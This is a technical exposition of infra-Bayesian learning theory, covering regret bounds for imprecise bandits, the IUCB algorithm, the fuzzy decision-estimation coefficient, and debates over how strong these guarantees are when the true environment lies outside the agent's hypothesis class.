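Nearly all the guarantees so far assume realizability, and they can fail completely if the true environment isn't in the class. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis describes only some properties of the environment and leaves the rest open. The agent then needs only one of its partial descriptions to be correct. This makes finite-time regret bounds possible in environments the agent can't fully model, but the bounds compare the agent with a lower benchmark.

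Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and regret is undiscounted.

### Why the truth is hard to include

An agent that is part of its world can't store a complete model of that world, because the world contains the agent and more. A complete model would also have to predict the agent's own actions, and the agent could consult it and do the opposite. A very broad prior doesn't solve the problem either. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that no-free-lunch theorems rule out a prior that treats all environments as equally possible, or even one that treats them all as possible.

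An agent that does well throughout a broad class of environments can still do badly outside it. David Matolcsi gives an example in his essay on performance guarantees. Action X always gives a reward of 1 and action Y always gives 0, and the agent knows this. At each step it also sees a light, which is green or red. In every environment in its class, the colour is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current action. The agent plays Y as long as the lights alternate between green and red, and plays X forever once the pattern breaks.

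In every environment in the class, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent's expected regret stays below 2.2 however long it runs. But if the true environment is just outside the class and makes the lights alternate forever, the agent always plays Y and its regret is m, the worst possible.

Adding the alternating lights to the class leaves the same problem with other sequences. Matolcsi next considers all POMDPs with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. All of them assign low probability to a long sequence in which the light is red exactly at the square-free steps, those whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1 (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). A policy can therefore play Y whenever it sees this sequence and still have low regret throughout the class, so a regret bound doesn't exclude such a policy, however strange it would be.

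A Bayes-optimal agent avoids this particular mistake if it knows that its actions don't affect the lights and its prior includes an environment in which every finite sequence of lights is possible. It then never plays Y, because switching to X would increase its expected reward.

### The best reward that can be guaranteed

adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, describes the theory as the groundwork for learning when the truth is outside the hypothesis space. Its simplest case is a bandit, which Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, works out in detail. A hypothesis H gives each arm x a credal set H(x), which is a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the environment may use any distribution in the set for the chosen arm, and its choice may depend on the whole history. The benchmark is the best reward that the agent could guarantee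 if it knew H:

guaranteed value of x = min over distributions ζ in H(x) of E[reward]

regret under H = N · (highest guaranteed value of any arm) − (lowest expected total reward of the agent over N rounds in any environment that H allows)

For example, suppose arm A pays 0.4 on average, and arm B's mean can take any value between 0.3 and 0.9 each round. The guaranteed values are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. Mixing the arms doesn't help, since choosing A with probability p guarantees only 0.4p + 0.3(1 − p). The benchmark for 1,000 rounds is therefore 400.

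| Mean of arm B | Always pulling A earns | Always pulling B earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in every round | 400 | 300 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 alternately | 400 | 600 |
| 0.9 in every round | 400 | 900 |

Under this hypothesis, always pulling A has zero regret, while always pulling B has a regret of 100 because it earns only 300 in the worst case. A Bayesian agent certain that B's mean is drawn uniformly from the range each round would expect a reward of 0.6 from B and always pull it.

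If an agent's regret under this hypothesis is at most 50, it earns at least 350 on average in every environment the hypothesis allows, even one that reacts to the agent's past choices. But the bound doesn't guarantee any of the extra 500 the agent could earn if B always paid 0.9. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is the usual benchmark in a related area of online learning.

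The benchmark rises if the agent's class also contains a more precise hypothesis that is true. For example, if B always gives a reward of at least 0.8 and the class contains this hypothesis, an agent with low regret under every hypothesis must collect a total reward of nearly 800. This partly answers the objection that planning for the worst case is too pessimistic. The agent considers the worst case only within each hypothesis, and it still has to learn which hypotheses are true.

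The full theory is somewhat more general than credal sets. In the finite setting of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), its basic objects combine a probabilistic part with an offset, which is a fixed amount added to the expected value.

### Bounds for imprecise bandits

Existing algorithms for adversarial bandits are enough when there are finitely many arms. They allow rewards to change arbitrarily over time, and with k arms they earn within order √(kN) of what the best single arm would have earned in the same rounds. In the example, arm A alone would have earned 400 on average, so the same bound applies to regret under the hypothesis.

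Kosoy is interested in problems with infinitely many arms, where the reward may change abruptly from one arm to the next. In one of her examples, a doctor chooses the doses of several medicines each month for a patient with three possible symptoms. The probability of symptom A depends on the treatment and on an unknown number specific to the patient. Symptom B is unpredictable, and the hypothesis places no constraint on it. The probability of symptom C depends on the treatment, on which of the other symptoms are present, and on four more unknown numbers. The doctor wants the treatment with the best guaranteed result, whatever determines symptom B.

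Her bound needs four assumptions:

- A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome, not the rest of the distribution.
- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too quickly with it.
- The hypotheses correspond to vectors in a space with D_Z dimensions, and the equations depend linearly on these vectors.

The algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the environment will do within it.

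1. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, which at first is the whole class.
2. It selects the plausible hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value, and the arm that achieves this value.
3. It pulls this arm until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the set substantially.
4. It discards the hypotheses that are too far from fitting this average. After τ pulls, the permitted distance is η/√τ, where η is a setting that depends on N. Then it returns to step 2.

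Suppose the selected hypothesis is false, but the average outcome still satisfies its equations. Because the reward is convex, the agent has earned at least the value that the hypothesis guaranteed. The algorithm chose the hypothesis optimistically, so this value is at least the benchmark as long as the true hypothesis is still in the set. The agent can therefore earn less than the benchmark only when the average outcome violates the equations, and that violation is evidence against the hypothesis. The agent never has to learn how the environment chooses among the permitted distributions.

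If some hypothesis in the class is true, the expected regret over N rounds is at most of order

R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N / S + C · D_Z²

up to logarithmic factors. Here D_W is the number of independent equations, C is the range of the reward, and R is the size of the largest hypothesis vector in a suitable norm. S is at most 1 and measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. If this angle is small, an average outcome can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from every outcome that does. Kosoy proves that some dependence on D_Z, R and S is unavoidable, but doesn't know whether this is true of D_W.

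The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, but the constants are large. In the medical example, D_Z is 10, D_W is 5, S is 1 and R is at most 12. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a version of the theorem with explicit constants gives no useful bound until the doctor has written about 1.7 × 10^13 monthly prescriptions.

If the class has a positive gap g, the bound improves to order log N, with g in the denominator. The class has such a gap if, for instance, the best arm's guaranteed value under every hypothesis is at least g above the highest mean that any inferior arm may have. The two-arm example has no such gap, because B's mean can be 0.9 while A guarantees only 0.4.

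The assumption about equations excludes hypotheses like "B's mean is between 0.3 and 0.9". Allowing such inequalities doesn't matter with two arms, but it can make learning very slow with infinitely many. Kosoy proves this with a family of problems in which each arm is a direction in D-dimensional space and each outcome is a point in a ball of radius 1. The reward, between −1 and 1, is how far the outcome lies in the chosen direction. In the limiting case, each hypothesis says that the average outcome lies at most ½ in some unknown direction u. The agent should choose the direction opposite to u, which guarantees an average reward of at least −½. But as long as it chooses badly, the environment can return the worst outcome for that arm, and the agent learns only that this outcome is permitted.

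Regret in this family grows at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 100 and N = 1,000,000 rounds, the average regret over all hypotheses is at least about 147,000, whereas √N is 1,000. The hypotheses have only about D parameters, so a small number of dimensions does not guarantee a √N bound when inequalities are allowed.

### Beyond linear hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to general classes in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which compares the reward a learner gives up with the information it gains. In their version, M̄ is the learner's guess about the environment, and each hypothesis M gives a set of distributions M(a) for every decision a. Their fuzzy coefficient is

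min over p, max over μ, of E[ best guaranteed reward under M − reward of a under M̄ ]

subject to E[ D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε²

The learner draws a from p, and an adversary assigns weights μ to the hypotheses M. When the guess is an ordinary environment, D² is its squared Hellinger distance from the set M(a) and is zero if M permits the guess. A vague hypothesis is hard to refute because it permits many guesses, but its guaranteed reward is usually low, so the learner loses little by failing to refute it.

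The coefficient is "fuzzy" because the adversary may give a hypothesis only part of its weight. Consider OnlyOne with 100 actions, a guess that no action gives a reward, and ε = 0.1. If the learner chooses uniformly, each environment has an average D² of 2/100 = 0.02, twice the permitted ε² = 0.01. A strict limit would exclude every environment and make the coefficient zero. Under the fuzzy limit, the adversary can give an environment a weight of ½, so the coefficient is ½. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* also shows that, for a compact class, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of the learner's information from its loss, using the best possible multiple.

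### What an agent may do with good luck

Matolcsi asks whether partial hypotheses prevent the failures he found with ordinary hypotheses when the true environment is outside the class. Suppose now that a green light gives a reward of 0.9, a red light gives nothing, and action X adds 0.1. The agent's actions don't affect the lights. Each hypothesis gives a range for the probability of red, which can take any value in that range at each step. The agent again plays Y while the lights alternate, and X after the first break in the pattern.

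The agent's regret is below 0.22 under each of these hypotheses. The pattern soon breaks unless the range allows the environment almost complete control of the lights. With that much control, the worst environment shows red at every step, and the benchmark is only about 0.1 per step. Alternating lights give the agent 0.45 per step even while it plays Y, so it does better than the benchmark. The guarantee holds, but the agent needlessly forgoes 0.1 at every step.

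Partial hypotheses help with the square-free sequence. Suppose the class includes the hypothesis that the light is green at every step divisible by 4 or 9, which makes no claim about the other steps. This hypothesis is true of the sequence and guarantees green on a third of the steps, so the benchmark is 0.9/3 + 0.1 = 0.4 per step. The sequence is green about 39.2% of the time, so an agent that always plays Y averages only 0.353 per step. Its regret would be 0.047 per step, so a sublinear regret bound rules this policy out.

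The two cases differ in how much of the environment's high reward the hypotheses explain. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, and none of its hypotheses explains this luck, its reward is already above its benchmark. It can then touch the stove and still satisfy the regret bound.

Matolcsi considers adding hypotheses that everything unrelated to the stove causes at most a certain average loss, but it is unclear what period to average over. Any fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. If the period is the agent's whole life, hypotheses must be allowed to depend on its length, and the agent would lose too much by testing some of these. One such hypothesis could be that the stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then turns things to gold. Testing this takes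 half the agent's life, however long that is. He concludes that the guarantees proved so far are fairly weak, though he thinks the theory may be a step towards better ones.

Kosoy agrees that a regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but replies that a natural algorithm would have no reason to do it. An optimistic algorithm follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if that hypothesis makes touching it worthwhile. This reply works only if the hypothesis's best policy is sensible, which it may not be. Under total ignorance, for example, the worst environment always produces the worst observation, so a policy that takes a slightly harmful action after each good observation has the same guaranteed value as one that never does.

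She looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude such policies, but found that the harmful action might be what causes the good observations. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never rule out a benefit. Cohen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents that must succeed in every computable environment.

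### Traps and large classes

An ordinary environment is a hypothesis whose credal sets each contain a single distribution, so the trap in HeavenHell still forces linear regret. We could replace its two environments with a single hypothesis under which one of the two first actions leads to heaven, without specifying which. If the environment fixes that action before the agent acts, tossing a coin guarantees an expected return of m/2 and has zero regret. But the agent is no safer than before, because the regret is zero only when measured against a benchmark that has fallen from m to m/2.

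Without traps, learning is often possible. Kosoy gives the example of a finite list of hypotheses about episodes, where nothing carries over from one episode to the next. An adversarial bandit algorithm can treat the best policy for each hypothesis as an arm. If each episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm's regret with N hypotheses and K episodes is of order √(NK). Matolcsi also reports a theorem of Kosoy's about environments with finitely many hidden states, where the credal set for the next state depends on the current state and action. A class of such hypotheses is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the environment chooses, but the theorem gives no rate.

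Large classes are a problem only if the agent tries to describe the environment completely. The bit-string class has no uniform regret bound, but a single partial hypothesis covers the whole class. It specifies only that at each step one of the two actions gives reward 1 and the other gives 0. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected total reward of m/2 over m steps, and no policy guarantees more, so coin tossing has zero regret under this hypothesis.

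We now add a second hypothesis, under which action 0 pays at every even step and either action may pay at each odd step. The agent can play 0 at even steps until this fails once, and toss a coin at all other times. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent earns the guaranteed ¾m. If only the first is true, its regret is at most ½, from the one even step at which action 0 fails. The agent thus learns a regularity that holds in infinitely many environments, with a regret bound known in advance, and does not have to predict the odd steps. If we instead made every bit string a separate hypothesis, the benchmark would return to m and there would again be no uniform bound.
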